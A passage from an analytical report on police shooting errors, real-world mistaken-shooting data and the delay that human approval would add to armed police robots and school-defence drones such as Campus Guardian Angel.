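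Taylor told Forensic that people tend to stick to their first understanding of an event and look for information that confirms it. Even someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would have trouble with a false report. Suppose a quick look at the object favors a phone over a gun by four to one. An officer who started with even odds would then think there was a 20% chance of a gun. If the dispatcher had convinced her that a gun was 80% likely, the same look would lower her estimate only to 50%.

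Faster reactions would not help this officer, because her mistake began before the man moved and a quicker decision would leave her less time to see anything that contradicted the dispatcher. She needs a better look at the object or some reason to doubt the report. Taylor's later experiment supports this. Officers with a lowered pistol fired slightly later and shot the man with the phone much less often. KUNM's *Low held gun can reduce police officer error study shows* reports that an update had wrongly suggested a gun in that scenario too. The officers' false belief could therefore be corrected.

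A robot could make the same error, and make it sooner, if its software treated the dispatcher's report as evidence of a gun. An approving officer who had heard the same report might not catch the error. She would be a more independent check if she had to identify the object before hearing the report, but she would then also lose the benefit of accurate reports.

False reports of weapons are also common enough to worry about. The director of a Michigan emergency dispatch centre told Johnson and colleagues that some callers invent a weapon to get the police to come faster. The researchers estimated from The Guardian's database of police shootings that in 55% of cases, officers had received information, correct or incorrect, about whether the suspect was armed.

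### What more realistic simulators add

In Taylor's simulator and several others, officers watch life-sized videos and respond with a weapon, instead of pressing a button in response to a photograph. These tests are closer to police work because the scene develops and the officer has to keep watching the suspect. In one experiment covered by *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. A player who sees one photograph and has 0.63 seconds to respond has little chance to shift their gaze this way.

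In realistic simulators, James, James and Vila (2016) described a "reverse racism effect", in which officers are more hesitant to shoot Black suspects than white ones. Pleskac and colleagues acknowledge that officers have sometimes reversed the usual racial pattern in such tests. Officers may take more care than they would on patrol if they suspect that an experiment is about race, but they would have the same reason to be careful in the computer game, where their response times still showed the usual bias. These conflicting results are a good reason not to assume that the bias has the same size, or even direction, outside the test that measured it.

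The table gives error rates for tests with and without a fixed deadline. The figures for Correll and colleagues are the estimates calculated above. The ends of each range for Pleskac and colleagues are the separate rates for Black and white men.

| Study | Participants | Time allowed | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correll and colleagues | 237 officers | 0.85 s | about 4% | about 4% |
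| Correll and colleagues | 127 civilians | 0.85 s | about 6% | about 5% |
| Pleskac and colleagues | 38 students | 0.75 s | 10–12% | 11–12% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 51 officers | 0.65 s | 15% (both errors combined) | |
| Johnson and colleagues | 102 students | 0.65 s | 21% (both errors combined) | |
| Correll and colleagues | 31 officers | 0.63 s | about 15% | about 11% |
| Correll and colleagues | 45 civilians | 0.63 s | about 32% | about 17% |
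| Pleskac and colleagues | 108 students | 0.63 s | 28–31% | 22–24% |
| Taylor, dispatch test | Officers told of a gun | No fixed limit | 62% | – |
| Taylor, dispatch test | Officers told of a phone | No fixed limit | 6% | – |
| KUNM, on Taylor's later test | Officers aiming a pistol | No fixed limit | 64% | – |
| KUNM, on Taylor's later test | Officers holding it at navel height | No fixed limit | 30% | – |

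The computer game results are fairly consistent in showing that officers err less than other people and that everyone errs more under a shorter deadline. The simulator results are not directly comparable. Taylor's officers faced one encounter instead of a hundred, and the man pulled out his phone abruptly, much as someone might draw a gun. The 62% rate applies to that unusual event combined with a false report, so it does not measure the share of unarmed people whom officers shoot.

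### How far the rates carry over

In Correll's game, half the men have guns. If officers shot 15% of the unarmed men and failed to shoot 11% of the armed men in 1,000 such encounters, they would shoot 445 armed men and 75 unarmed ones, so about one in seven of the people they shot would be unarmed. If only 50 of the 1,000 men were armed and the error rates stayed the same, officers would shoot about 45 armed men and 143 unarmed ones. About three quarters of the people they shot would then be unarmed, although the officers would be no worse at recognising guns.

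Officers' error rates would probably change, however, because people who expect few guns become more reluctant to shoot. In Johnson and colleagues' first experiment, false alarms were less common and misses more common in the rounds without a weapon warning, where only a quarter of the men were armed. The calculation should therefore not be used as a forecast, but it shows that the same test result can mean very different things on the street.

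Error rates also depend on what people stand to gain or lose. In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues varied how 102 female students scored points. When the scoring favoured shooting, the students shot 39% of unarmed men and failed to shoot 19% of armed ones. When it favoured holding fire, the figures were 21% and 40%. The students mostly exchanged one error for the other, and their overall performance changed little. Officers might do the same if their department began to punish one kind of mistake more severely. Johnson and colleagues used no points in the tests with officers, who had complained that a score trivialised the decision.

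The game also counts shooting any armed man as correct, which the police should not do. In a real encounter, he might be holding the gun at his side or about to put it down, and using force against him could be a false alarm even if the officer correctly identified the gun. Pleskac and colleagues point out that real officers must continuously assess the threat, and that a gun is only one part of it. Players also cannot move back, take cover or ask the man to show his hands. They are in no danger, so the game leaves out fear, which may cause real mistakes and which researchers have studied separately.

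Some of these weaknesses matter less for an approving officer than for a patrol officer. Like the officers in the test, she would look at a screen, press a button and be in no danger, so the game may imitate her job better than the one Correll designed it to imitate. If she had to approve force within 0.63 seconds, she could plausibly err about as often as the rushed officers did. With a little more time and a clear view, she might make considerably fewer errors.

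The robot's camera might not give the approving officer a clear view. Pleskac and colleagues blurred the objects in one of their student experiments. Misses rose from 9% to 13%, but false alarms fell from 12% to 10%. Students apparently needed to see something gun-like before they would shoot. That habit would be reassuring in an officer, at least where only the robot was at risk. But the students had no machine telling them that the blurred object was a gun, as an officer might.

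A machine's proposal to fire might affect officers as Johnson's written warning affected players. The warning was right three times in four but still made players more likely to shoot unarmed men. The comparison is imperfect, because a warning is not a request for approval and the players did not know how it was produced. An officer might trust software more than a line of text, or be more sceptical of it if she had seen it make mistakes.

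## How often officers err in real shootings

Philadelphia police shootings involved 382 suspects between 2007 and 2013, and in 29 cases, about one in 13, an officer had mistaken a harmless object or movement for a threat. These figures come from Fachner and Carter's *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department* (2015), a review sponsored by the US Justice Department. They do not show how often officers misjudge people, because police records rarely include the times when an officer recognised a phone and held fire. Hit rates are easier to find, but they measure aim rather than judgement.

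### Four kinds of error

Police use the term "mistake-of-fact shooting" when an officer shoots someone she wrongly believes is armed or attacking. If a robot's software made the same mistake, an approving officer could stop the robot, provided she had enough time and a good enough view to notice the mistake.

An officer may also be right about the threat but miss, or hit someone else. Fachner and Carter mention five bystanders caught in crossfire. A robot might well aim better than a frightened officer with a pistol. Human approval cannot improve the robot's aim, but the approving officer might notice a child behind the target. If she took a second to approve, the target might move in that time.

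A third error is to draw the wrong weapon. In 2021 Kim Potter, a Minnesota officer, killed Daunte Wright with her pistol when she meant to use her Taser. Neither the Philadelphia review nor the New York figures below have a separate category for this error, so they cannot show how common it is. A robot with two weapons could make the same error if its software or operator selected the wrong one, though a robot with only a Taser could not. An approval screen that named the weapon would give someone a chance to catch the error.

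The last error, failing to act in time, is the hardest to count. Suspects' gunfire wounded six Philadelphia officers and killed one during the seven years, but the figures do not show whether a quicker decision would have saved any of them. Shooting records also leave out cases where an officer hesitates and never fires while a man stabs a passer-by. A fast machine might prevent some of these failures, but waiting for human approval would tend to cause more.

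### Mistake-of-fact shootings

Fachner and Carter counted 394 shootings from 2007 to 2014 and analysed the 364 up to 2013 in detail. They included shots that missed, which matters because 30% of the suspects were not injured. Of the 382 suspects, 59 were unarmed.

| Why the shooting involved an unarmed suspect | Suspects | Share of all 382 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer misread an object or movement | 29 | 7.6% |
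| Physical struggle with the officer | 20 | 5.2% |
| Toy or fake gun | 6 | 1.6% |
| Companion of an armed suspect | 3 | 0.8% |
| Accidental shot | 1 | 0.3% |

Misperceived threats therefore account for 49% of the unarmed suspects. The misread objects included phones, and the misread movements included tugging at a waistband.

In many of the 20 struggles with unarmed suspects, officers said that the suspect had tried to take their gun, and some of those suspects may have been a real danger. The toy-gun cases count as false alarms, and adding them to the misread objects and movements brings the total to 35, or 9%.

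The true number could be higher. The review could not determine whether another 22 suspects were armed, in some cases because an officer reported a gun that nobody recovered. It also classified suspects by weapon, so a man who was about to put down his knife would count as armed. The data came from the police department's records, which presumably rely heavily on what officers said they saw.

Darkness may have contributed to some of the mistakes. Nearly half of the shootings with a recorded time took place between 8 p.m. and midnight. Fachner and Carter do not break down the misperceptions by hour, so it is unclear how many of them officers would have avoided with more light or more time.

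Officers misread an object or movement in 8.8% of cases with Black suspects and 3.1% of cases with white suspects. The 3.1% represents a single person, and the difference was not statistically significant. In cases with Black suspects, the rate was 11.4% for Black officers and 6.8% for white officers, but these rates were also based on small numbers. The review neither confirms nor rules out the racial bias found in some shooting tests.

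California's figures are more recent but less precise. According to the California Department of Justice's *Use of Force Incident Reporting 2025* (2026), police fired at 246 people in 2025 and hit 204 of them. Officers believed that 227 of the 246 were armed. In fact, 220 were armed, 22 were not, and four fled before anyone could find out.

The tables do not match each officer's belief to the person concerned, but the totals limit how many mistakes there could have been. At most 224 people were armed or fled, so at least three of the 227 whom officers thought were armed must have been unarmed. The number of unarmed people among them cannot have been higher than 22. Officers therefore fired at an unarmed person they believed to be armed in 1% to 9% of cases. Philadelphia's 7.6% is within that range. California also counts replica guns as weapons, and 21 of the people had one.

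Officers seem to make more mistakes about weapons when they use force other than shooting. The same tables cover people whom police seriously injured or killed with dogs, Tasers, batons or bare hands, along with some who were less badly hurt in the same incidents. Officers thought 106 of these people were armed, but only 53 people in the whole group were, so at least half of those beliefs were wrong. The force was not necessarily unjustified, and officers may assume that someone whose hands are hidden is armed. But a robot with a Taser could use force because of the same mistake.

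A count of deaths would miss most mistaken shootings. *Civilians Killed by Police in 2015* looked for signs of misperceived threats in 990 fatal shootings compiled by The Washington Post. But in Philadelphia, only 23% of the suspects police shot at died. If the same was true elsewhere, a database of deaths would leave out more than three quarters of the people police shot at.

### Hit rates

A hit rate can mean the share of bullets that hit the intended person or the share of shootings in which at least one bullet did. If an officer fires ten rounds and one hits, the hit rate is 10% by the first measure, but the second counts the whole shooting as a hit.

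The New York figures come from a 2008 evaluation of police firearms training by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The evaluation separated gunfights from shootings in which the suspect did not fire back. Donner and Popovich (2018), in *Hitting (or missing) the mark*, studied Dallas shootings with one officer and one suspect. The Dallas numbers come from *Field Shooting Accuracy Study*, a Substack summary of their results. The Los Angeles figure in the table is the least reliable because it comes from Pistol Wizard's *Police Shooting Stats*, a hobby site that summarises police reports.

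| City and years | Conditions | Measure | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 1998–2006 | Suspect fired too | Bullets | 18% |
| New York, 1998–2006 | Suspect did not fire | Bullets | 30% |
| Philadelphia, 2007–2013 | All 364 shootings | Bullets | 18% |
| Los Angeles, 2014–2018 | All police shootings | Bullets | 32% |
| Dallas, 2003–2017 | One officer, one suspect (134 shootings) | Bullets | 35% |
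| Dallas, 2003–2017 | One officer, one suspect (149 shootings) | At least one hit | 54% |

Accuracy varies with distance, light and the number of shots fired. New York officers hit with 37% of rounds at seven yards (6.4 metres) or less and with 23% at longer range. In Dallas, suspects were more likely to be hit in daylight. Philadelphia officers who fired a single shot hit more than half the time, but the rate dropped sharply in longer exchanges. Part of the reason may be that an officer who hits with her first bullet has less need to fire a second.

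Police1 describes a study in which officers hit with 80% of their rounds when alone and 60% when several fired. Those rates are so far above the others that they probably reflect an unusual set of cases. PolitiFact found no readily available national figure when it checked a claim about police marksmanship.

None of these rates measures whether the officer should have fired. An officer who fires once at a man holding a phone and hits him has a perfect hit rate. In Dallas, officers were more accurate against unarmed suspects than against armed ones, perhaps because nobody was shooting at the officers. A department that judged its officers by hit rate could therefore score some of its most doubtful shootings highest.

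In 2021 a Dallas officer fired at an unarmed man standing still with his hands in the air, according to John Fullinwider, a co-founder of the campaign group Mothers Against Police Brutality, writing in Dallas Weekly. The officer missed, and the man went home that night. The police chief suspended the officer for 45 days. A table of hit rates would count the incident only as a miss, and it would have looked worse if the bullet had struck the man.

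Better aim could make a robot more dangerous to people it misjudges. Suppose officers wrongly decide to shoot 100 people and hit 54 of them, as the overall Dallas rate would suggest. A robot that made the same 100 mistakes but hit its target 95% of the time would hit 95 people. If its software were no better than officers at recognising threats, an approval step would have to stop about 43 of the 100 mistakes to bring the number of people hit down to 54.

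### The missing denominator

The rate at which officers wrongly shoot harmless people is the number of those shootings divided by the number of harmless people officers had to decide whether to shoot. Police records give a rough count of the shootings. The count of harmless people would have to include, for example, everyone who pulled out a phone in front of a nervous officer and was unharmed, and most of those encounters are not recorded.

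Philadelphia's 7.6% is the share of suspects in police shootings whom officers had misread, whereas a shooting test measures the share of harmless people whom officers shoot. The gap between 7.6% and the 62% in Taylor's simulator therefore does not show that officers judge better on the street.

New York's figures for 2006 show how much the denominator matters. Police intentionally shot at people in 60 incidents that year. RAND does not say how many were mistakes, but suppose five were, about the same share as in Philadelphia.

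| Denominator | Number in 2006 | Five mistakes as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents in which police shot at people | 60 | 8% |
| Recorded stops in which an officer drew a gun | 4,449 | 0.1% |
| All recorded stops | 506,489 | 0.001% |

The same five mistakes amount to one in every 12 police shootings or one in every 100,000 stops. The stop figures are only rough denominators, because some shootings do not begin with a recorded stop and officers also meet people in other ways.

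The middle row is the most relevant, but it is still a poor match. An officer may point a gun at someone without coming close to firing, and some of the people in those 4,449 stops were presumably dangerous. Officers also decide not to shoot while their guns are still holstered.

Measuring mistaken shootings against all police contacts makes almost any department's record look good. The LAPD's *L.A.P.D. Public Contacts Snapshot* (2025) gives preliminary figures of 1,046,605 stops and calls and 1,654 uses of force in 2025. Los Angeles police had 47 shootings that year, up from 29 in 2024, CALÓ News reports. Even if all 47 had been mistakes, the department could have said that more than 99.99% of its contacts involved no mistaken shooting.

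*What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?* (Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues, 2017) makes a better comparison, between 207 Dallas shootings and 1,702 cases in which officers drew their guns but did not shoot. Officers may shoot less often after drawing a gun than the one time in nine these counts suggest. The 207 shootings probably span well over a decade, since Dallas had 231 in the 15 years that Donner and Popovich examined, and the records of drawn guns may cover fewer years. The comparison is more useful for learning what distinguishes the two kinds of case.

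Shootings are so rare that a robot's error rate would also be hard to measure in the field. *Hitting the Target (or Not)* (White, 2006) cites an older estimate that the average officer would have to work 198 years in Dallas, or 694 in New York, to be expected to kill a suspect. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a robot's shootings were mistaken, a department would need about 300 shootings in a row without a mistake. Los Angeles would take more than six years to reach that number at its 2025 rate, even if the robot replaced officers in every shooting. A department could learn the error rate sooner by recording every proposal to use force, including those the approving officer rejected, and checking afterwards whether force was justified.

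### How many shootings were split-second decisions

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often officers err in real shootings. California's reporting law requires the date, time and place of each incident, the weapons and the reason for using force, but it does not specifically require a record of how long the officer had to decide.

Gunfire from the suspect is the clearest sign of an emergency. In Philadelphia, 13% of suspects fired at officers, and in New York in 2006, 13 of the 60 incidents were gunfights. These figures do not measure how often officers had to decide in a split second. A suspect who raises a gun may leave no time to think even if he never fires, and a suspect may also start shooting after officers have had an hour to prepare.

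Critics of the police argue that officers often create the time pressure themselves. Suppose an officer working alone chases a man down an alley and follows him round a corner. She ends up a few feet from him, without cover, and he turns with something in his hand. She may have only half a second to decide, but she would have had longer if she had stopped at the corner and waited for help. The criminologist James Fyfe used the term "split-second syndrome" to criticise the habit of judging only the last moment and excusing the choices that led up to it.

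Some evidence suggests that such choices matter. About a third of Philadelphia police shootings involved a foot chase, though in some cases the chase came after the shots. About a quarter of the people California police fired at in 2025 had a knife or another stabbing weapon. Distance protects an officer from a knife far better than from a gun, so in at least some of those cases the officer might have gained time by moving back. Moving back would not have helped if the attacker was already close to the officer or to someone else.

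Police departments have partly accepted the argument. Philadelphia's rules forbid officers to create the need for deadly force through "overly aggressive, unnecessary, or improper actions". Yet Fachner and Carter found that the department's internal shooting investigations largely neglected tactics. RAND recommended that New York formally review the tactics used before a shooting. If investigators look only at whether the officer reasonably feared for her life when she fired, their files will make more shootings look unavoidable than were. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that courts must also look beyond that moment.

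New York's experience suggests that police can shoot less without putting themselves in more danger. In 1972 the department restricted when officers could fire and began to review every shot. RAND cites a study by Fyfe, covering 1971 to 1975, which found that police shootings fell after the change, as did officers' injuries and deaths. Other changes in those years may have contributed, but the result suggests that officers could have avoided more than a few of the earlier shootings.

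Defenders of the police rightly reply that some attacks leave no choice. The armed suspects in Blair and colleagues' experiment often fired before the officer could, and no tactic helps an officer who walks into an ambush. Officers also do not choose most of the emergencies they attend. *LAPD officer-involved shootings up nearly 50%* (Cota-Robles, 2025) reports that nearly 82% of Los Angeles police shootings in the first part of 2025 began with citizens, apparently through their calls. In Philadelphia, calls accounted for only about half. Even on a call, though, officers usually have some choice about how close to get and how quickly.

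The city's police chief, Jim McDonnell, said more people had become willing to attack officers with firearms, Audacy reports. Mayor Karen Bass said she was particularly concerned about the role of mental illness, according to CALÓ News. Both may be right about different cases. Across California, officers saw signs of mental disability in 47 of the 204 people they shot and hit in 2025. Talking and waiting might have helped some of those 47 people, but the figures do not show how many were already attacking someone.

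A Philadelphia shooting in 2012 shows why it would be difficult to sort cases by whether officers made a split-second decision. A man had fired a revolver at motorists and buildings, and officers surrounded the area. He then moved towards them and fired, and 16 officers shot back. They had time to take up positions and agree on a plan before he advanced, but almost no time to decide once he fired, so the classification depends on which moment one measures from.

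## How much time an approval step adds

An approval step would add about two and a half seconds to a robot's use of force if the officer already understood the situation and answered promptly. If she first had to work out what was going on, it could add half a minute or more. Nobody appears to have timed approval on an armed police robot, so these estimates rest mainly on studies of self-driving and remotely operated vehicles. A delay of two and a half seconds would make the robot far too slow to stop a man who is already raising a gun, but it would hardly matter in a siege.

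### Adding up the steps

In the car park, the robot's software first has to detect the raised object. The robot then alerts the officer and sends her the video. She works out what she is looking at, decides, and presses the button. Her command travels back to the robot, which fires. The total time is

*T* = detection + link + grasp + decision + return link + action

| Step | Illustrative time | Basis |
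| --- | --- | --- |
| Software detects the object | 0.1 s | Assumption |
| Alert and video reach the officer | 0.2 s | Robotaxi companies report averages of 0.1 to 0.3 s |
| Officer grasps the scene | 1.5 s | Assumption; driving studies vary enormously |
| Officer decides and presses | 0.6 s | Shooting tests give about half a second |
| Command reaches the robot | 0.2 s | Robotaxi companies report averages of 0.08 to 0.25 s |
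| Robot fires | 0.2 s | Assumption |
| **Total** | **2.8 s** | |

A robot that fired without approval would still need 0.3 seconds to detect the object and act, so approval adds 2.5 of the 2.8 seconds. The total may count a little time twice, because the officers' half-second in the shooting tests also included recognising an object.

The link times come from companies whose driverless taxis ask remote staff for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 0.15 seconds to its American centres and 0.25 seconds to staff abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that Motional's signals took 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and 0.08 seconds to return. An allowance of 0.2 seconds each way therefore seems fair for normal conditions, but it would be too low for a slow connection. May Mobility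 reported a worst case of 0.5 seconds, which would add 0.6 seconds to the sum if it applied in both directions. The companies supplied these figures themselves, and a robot deep inside a concrete building might have a poorer connection than a taxi on a street.

Because of link delay, the officer also always sees the scene slightly late. Even if she pressed the button as soon as an image reached her, that image would be 0.6 seconds old when the robot fired, and the man could have dropped the object by then. The robot could check the scene again before firing and cancel if the object was gone, but this second check is not a dependable safeguard. All seven robotaxi companies told the senator's office that their cars ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

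### How long people take to grasp a scene

The 1.5 seconds for grasping the scene is the most doubtful figure in the sum. Most of the relevant research concerns cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. This roughly corresponds to the time the officer needs to grasp the scene and decide, which is 2.1 seconds in the sum.

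An earlier analysis cited in the review found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. The officer's 2.1 seconds falls between the two averages.

Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the average. Busier scenes also slow people down. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. For the same reason, an officer looking for a gunman in a crowded corridor might respond more slowly than one looking at a single man in a car park.

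A driver can touch the brake before she understands what is happening, and she is already in the car, whereas a remote operator may join with no idea of what came before. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) collected evidence on how long people take to build up a picture of a scene. In one study, people who watched videos of a three-lane road needed between 7 and 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds.

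The same article describes field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. Remote operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds on average when it signaled for help but could not give the cause. Replacing the 1.5 seconds in the sum with those figures raises the total to about 30 seconds and 163 seconds.

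Those totals are probably too high for the car park. The officer only has to judge whether one man has a gun and is threatening someone with it, not reconstruct a road or diagnose a fault, and a box around his hand would show her where to look. The remote operators also had less reason to hurry. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a sequence in which the vehicle alerts the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill, and the operator takes over only then. A police robot can also stop, but the man may carry on with what he is doing.

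The difference between 29 and 162 seconds is still useful to anyone designing an approval screen. An officer will probably respond faster to an alert that reads "possible handgun, right hand" than to one that reads only "threat". But the more specific wording may also lead her to see a handgun that isn't there.

### What the delay costs

The suspects in Blair and colleagues' experiment fired an average of 0.38 seconds after they began to move, so a robot that needed 2.8 seconds to react with approval would fire about 2.4 seconds after the suspect. In this example, a robot acting alone would take 0.3 seconds and fire 0.08 seconds before the suspect, but that lead depends on two assumed numbers.

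The same 2.8 seconds is about 2% of a shooting that lasts two minutes and 0.04% of a siege that lasts two hours. What matters, though, is how much harm the attacker does in that time:

expected cost of delay = harm per second × delay

If an attacker shoots one person every 10 seconds, a 2.8-second delay adds 0.28 victims per attack on average, or 28 over 100 attacks. Approval itself accounts for 2.5 of those seconds, which add 0.25 victims. A 30-second delay would add three victims per attack, so a department that intended to use approval in such emergencies would have good reason to measure how quickly its officers understood the video.

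This formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily and that the robot's force would end it. If the force worked only half the time, delaying it would add half as much harm on average. The formula fits poorly when a man intends to fire a single shot, because the harm then depends on whether the robot acts before that shot. During a siege in which nobody is being hurt, delay adds almost no harm until the situation changes.

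Delay also adds no victims when the robot has proposed force against a harmless person. If only one proposal in ten were justified, the delay would add an average of 0.028 victims per proposal instead of 0.28. The better the software is at avoiding false alarms, the larger the share of approval delays that occur in real emergencies.

The sum also leaves out any delay between the robot firing and the force taking effect. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, found a similar lag in recordings of ordinary driving. They examined 2,031 cases in which a driver took over from an assistance system while closing on the car ahead. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2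 seconds after the system switched off, because the car had not yet slowed enough. Similarly, pepper spray that a robot releases after 2.8 seconds might not stop an attacker until several seconds later.

### Campus Guardian Angel

Campus Guardian Angel, a drone system for American schools, illustrates the conflict between permission and speed. The Texas company Mithril Defense makes it to confront a gunman before the police arrive. Deltona High School in Florida began using it in autumn 2026 and was the first school in the country to install it, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram an attacker at up to 60 miles per hour.

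A remote pilot operates the system, so there is no machine proposal to approve, but the question remains whether the pilot should wait for a police officer's permission.

LaGrone's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* describes 40 drones at Deltona, a Florida school. Their pilots sit in Austin, more than 1,000 miles away. The distance itself adds little delay, since a signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 miles in about 0.01 seconds. Processing the video and passing it through networks usually takes longer.

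The company assigns seven people to each response in addition to the pilots, according to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*. One tracks the attacker, another picks the best views from the school's cameras, and a tactical commander with hostage-rescue experience directs the operation. The other four talk to police, teachers and whoever raised the alarm. Education Week (2026) reports that the crew includes five pilots from competitive drone racing, along with experienced emergency dispatchers and former SWAT officers. Dividing the work this way could shorten the time needed to understand the scene, because the pilot does not have to search a dozen camera feeds while flying, but few police departments could keep a team this large on standby for a robot with a Taser.

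The company aims to launch within 5 seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Press accounts differ on the 15-second target. Police1 describes it as reaching the attacker, CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* as locating him, and The Colorado Sun (2026) as steering the drone towards him. The differences matter because a team might locate a gunman on camera within 15 seconds and still have a corridor and a closed door between him and the nearest drone.

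Even if the company met all three targets, an attacker who hit one person every 10 seconds would hit six people in the minute between the alert and the end of the attack. An approval that took 2.8 seconds would lengthen that minute by less than 5%, and wouldn't lengthen it at all if a police officer watched the video and gave permission while the drone was still on its way.

Police1 reports that Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, told USA Today the company would ask local police for permission to use force but would not wait for it in an emergency. He also says, in KERA News' *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (2026), that the drones come out only when a staff member has reported an imminent threat to life. Together, these statements suggest that almost every launch would count as an emergency, so the need for police permission would rarely delay or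 prevent the use of force. The effective check would be the judgement of the pilot and the tactical commander, who work for the company.

A reasonable argument for not waiting is that an officer driving to the school may be unable to watch the video, and reaching someone with the authority to decide might take longer than flying the drone there. But the company could solve much of this problem in advance, for instance by agreeing with the sheriff which officer answers requests for approval and what the pilots may do if nobody answers within 10 seconds.

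Nobody has tested the targets in a real attack. Marston acknowledges that the drones have never been used in a school shooting, cannot break through doors, and could be shot down by a gunman. The company had given 25 demonstrations by early 2026, according to Hartman in the Texas Tribune feature *Photos*, and has taken part in exercises with a Texas school district and the FBI. The participants in these events knew that an attack was coming, and school safety experts quoted in Education Week's *See The Drones States Are Testing to Stop School Shootings* (2026) caution that real shootings are much less predictable. At least five of the participating schools in Florida and Georgia did not yet have a working system when Police1 published its article.

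Critics also fear that the drones could hit the wrong person. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, told Straight Arrow that the plan seems to assume an isolated and easily recognised attacker, which may not be true in the first moments. Marston replied that people fly all the drones under the direction of an experienced commander. This safeguard depends on those people having time to look, and a 15-second target makes that harder.

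A competitor, Brecourt Solutions, says its indoor drone can start even faster, beginning its launch 0.2 seconds after a system detects an incident, according to Volný's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?*, a Czech news report. As the article notes, this does not include the time needed to reach an attacker. A human operator still does most of the flying, so a quick launch would leave most of the total approval time unchanged.

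### Robots against a simulated school shooter

A virtual reality experiment gives some idea of what a robot might achieve without human delay. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) used data from 150 men, mostly young, recruited from university students and faculty. Each played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School and tried to shoot as many characters as possible in five minutes.

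In four groups of 30, each player faced two robots, one on each floor. In three of these groups the robots were "aggressive": they predicted where the player would be five seconds later and raced there. In the fourth they were "passive" and followed the player from five metres away. The robots got in the way and, in some groups, used lights, a siren and smoke, but they did not shoot or ram anyone. A fifth group of 30, from an earlier study, faced no robot.

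| Robots | Average number of victims |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no lights, siren or smoke | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most disruptive robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6%, and this remained statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons. Smoke seems to account for most of this reduction. The difference between the aggressive and passive approaches could be due to chance. Across all the robot groups combined, victims fell by 25.5%, but that result narrowly lost significance after the correction.

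The experiment did not test approval, and the robots were unrealistically capable. Their programmers gave them the shooter's position from surveillance cameras and left out sensor errors and real-world delays. The comparison group is another weakness, because its players came from an earlier study and may have differed from the later ones in ways unrelated to robots. McClurg cites earlier work finding that role-players resembled real school shooters in the number of victims, shots fired and accuracy. That makes the setting more credible, but unlike a real shooter, a player risks nothing by ignoring a siren.

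The results can still refine the estimate of how many victims a delay adds. Players without a robot shot one character every 8.5 seconds, close to the rate of one every 10 seconds in the earlier calculation. The best robots prevented 16.4 shootings over 300 seconds, or about 0.055 per second. If they prevented shootings at a steady rate, starting them 2.8 seconds late would have added about 0.15 victims. This is roughly half the earlier estimate, because these robots slowed the attack without ending it. Starting them 30 seconds late would have added about 1.6 victims.

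### How the approval design changes the delay

A department can shorten the delay by having an officer already watching when the robot proposes force, by limiting the time she has to object, or by giving permission in advance. Requiring a senior officer to agree lengthens the delay. The table applies the same illustrative figures to each design.

| Design | Time until the robot fires | Added to a robot acting alone | Extra victims at one every 10 s |
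| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior authorisation | 0.3 s | none | 0 |
| Approval by an officer already watching | 1.3 s | 1.0 s | 0.10 |
| Veto within two seconds | 2.3 s | 2.0 s | 0.20 |
| Approval by an officer called in by the alert | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Approval by an officer, then by a senior officer | 5.1 s | 4.8 s | 0.48 |

**Continuous monitoring** removes the 1.5 seconds for grasping the scene if the officer has been following it. Wang and Zhou found that drivers supervising a car's assistance system often act without a prompt. In 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, they had begun to intervene before the system switched off. But the data include only takeovers, so they don't measure how often drivers failed to step in when they should have.

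Continuous monitoring also takes a lot of staff. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and they do not watch the vehicles all the time. A police department with one armed robot at one incident could have somebody watch it throughout, but a city with dozens of drones answering calls would find that much harder.

**A veto with a time limit** caps the delay, but it may save less time than it appears to. Suppose the robot waits two seconds after sending the alert. The two link delays take 0.4 seconds, which leaves the officer 1.6. If she wasn't already watching, she needs 2.1 seconds to understand the scene and decide, so her veto arrives half a second too late. The window would have to be at least 2.5 seconds for her veto to arrive in time. With a 2.5-second window, the robot would fire after 2.8 seconds, which is as long as approval takes.

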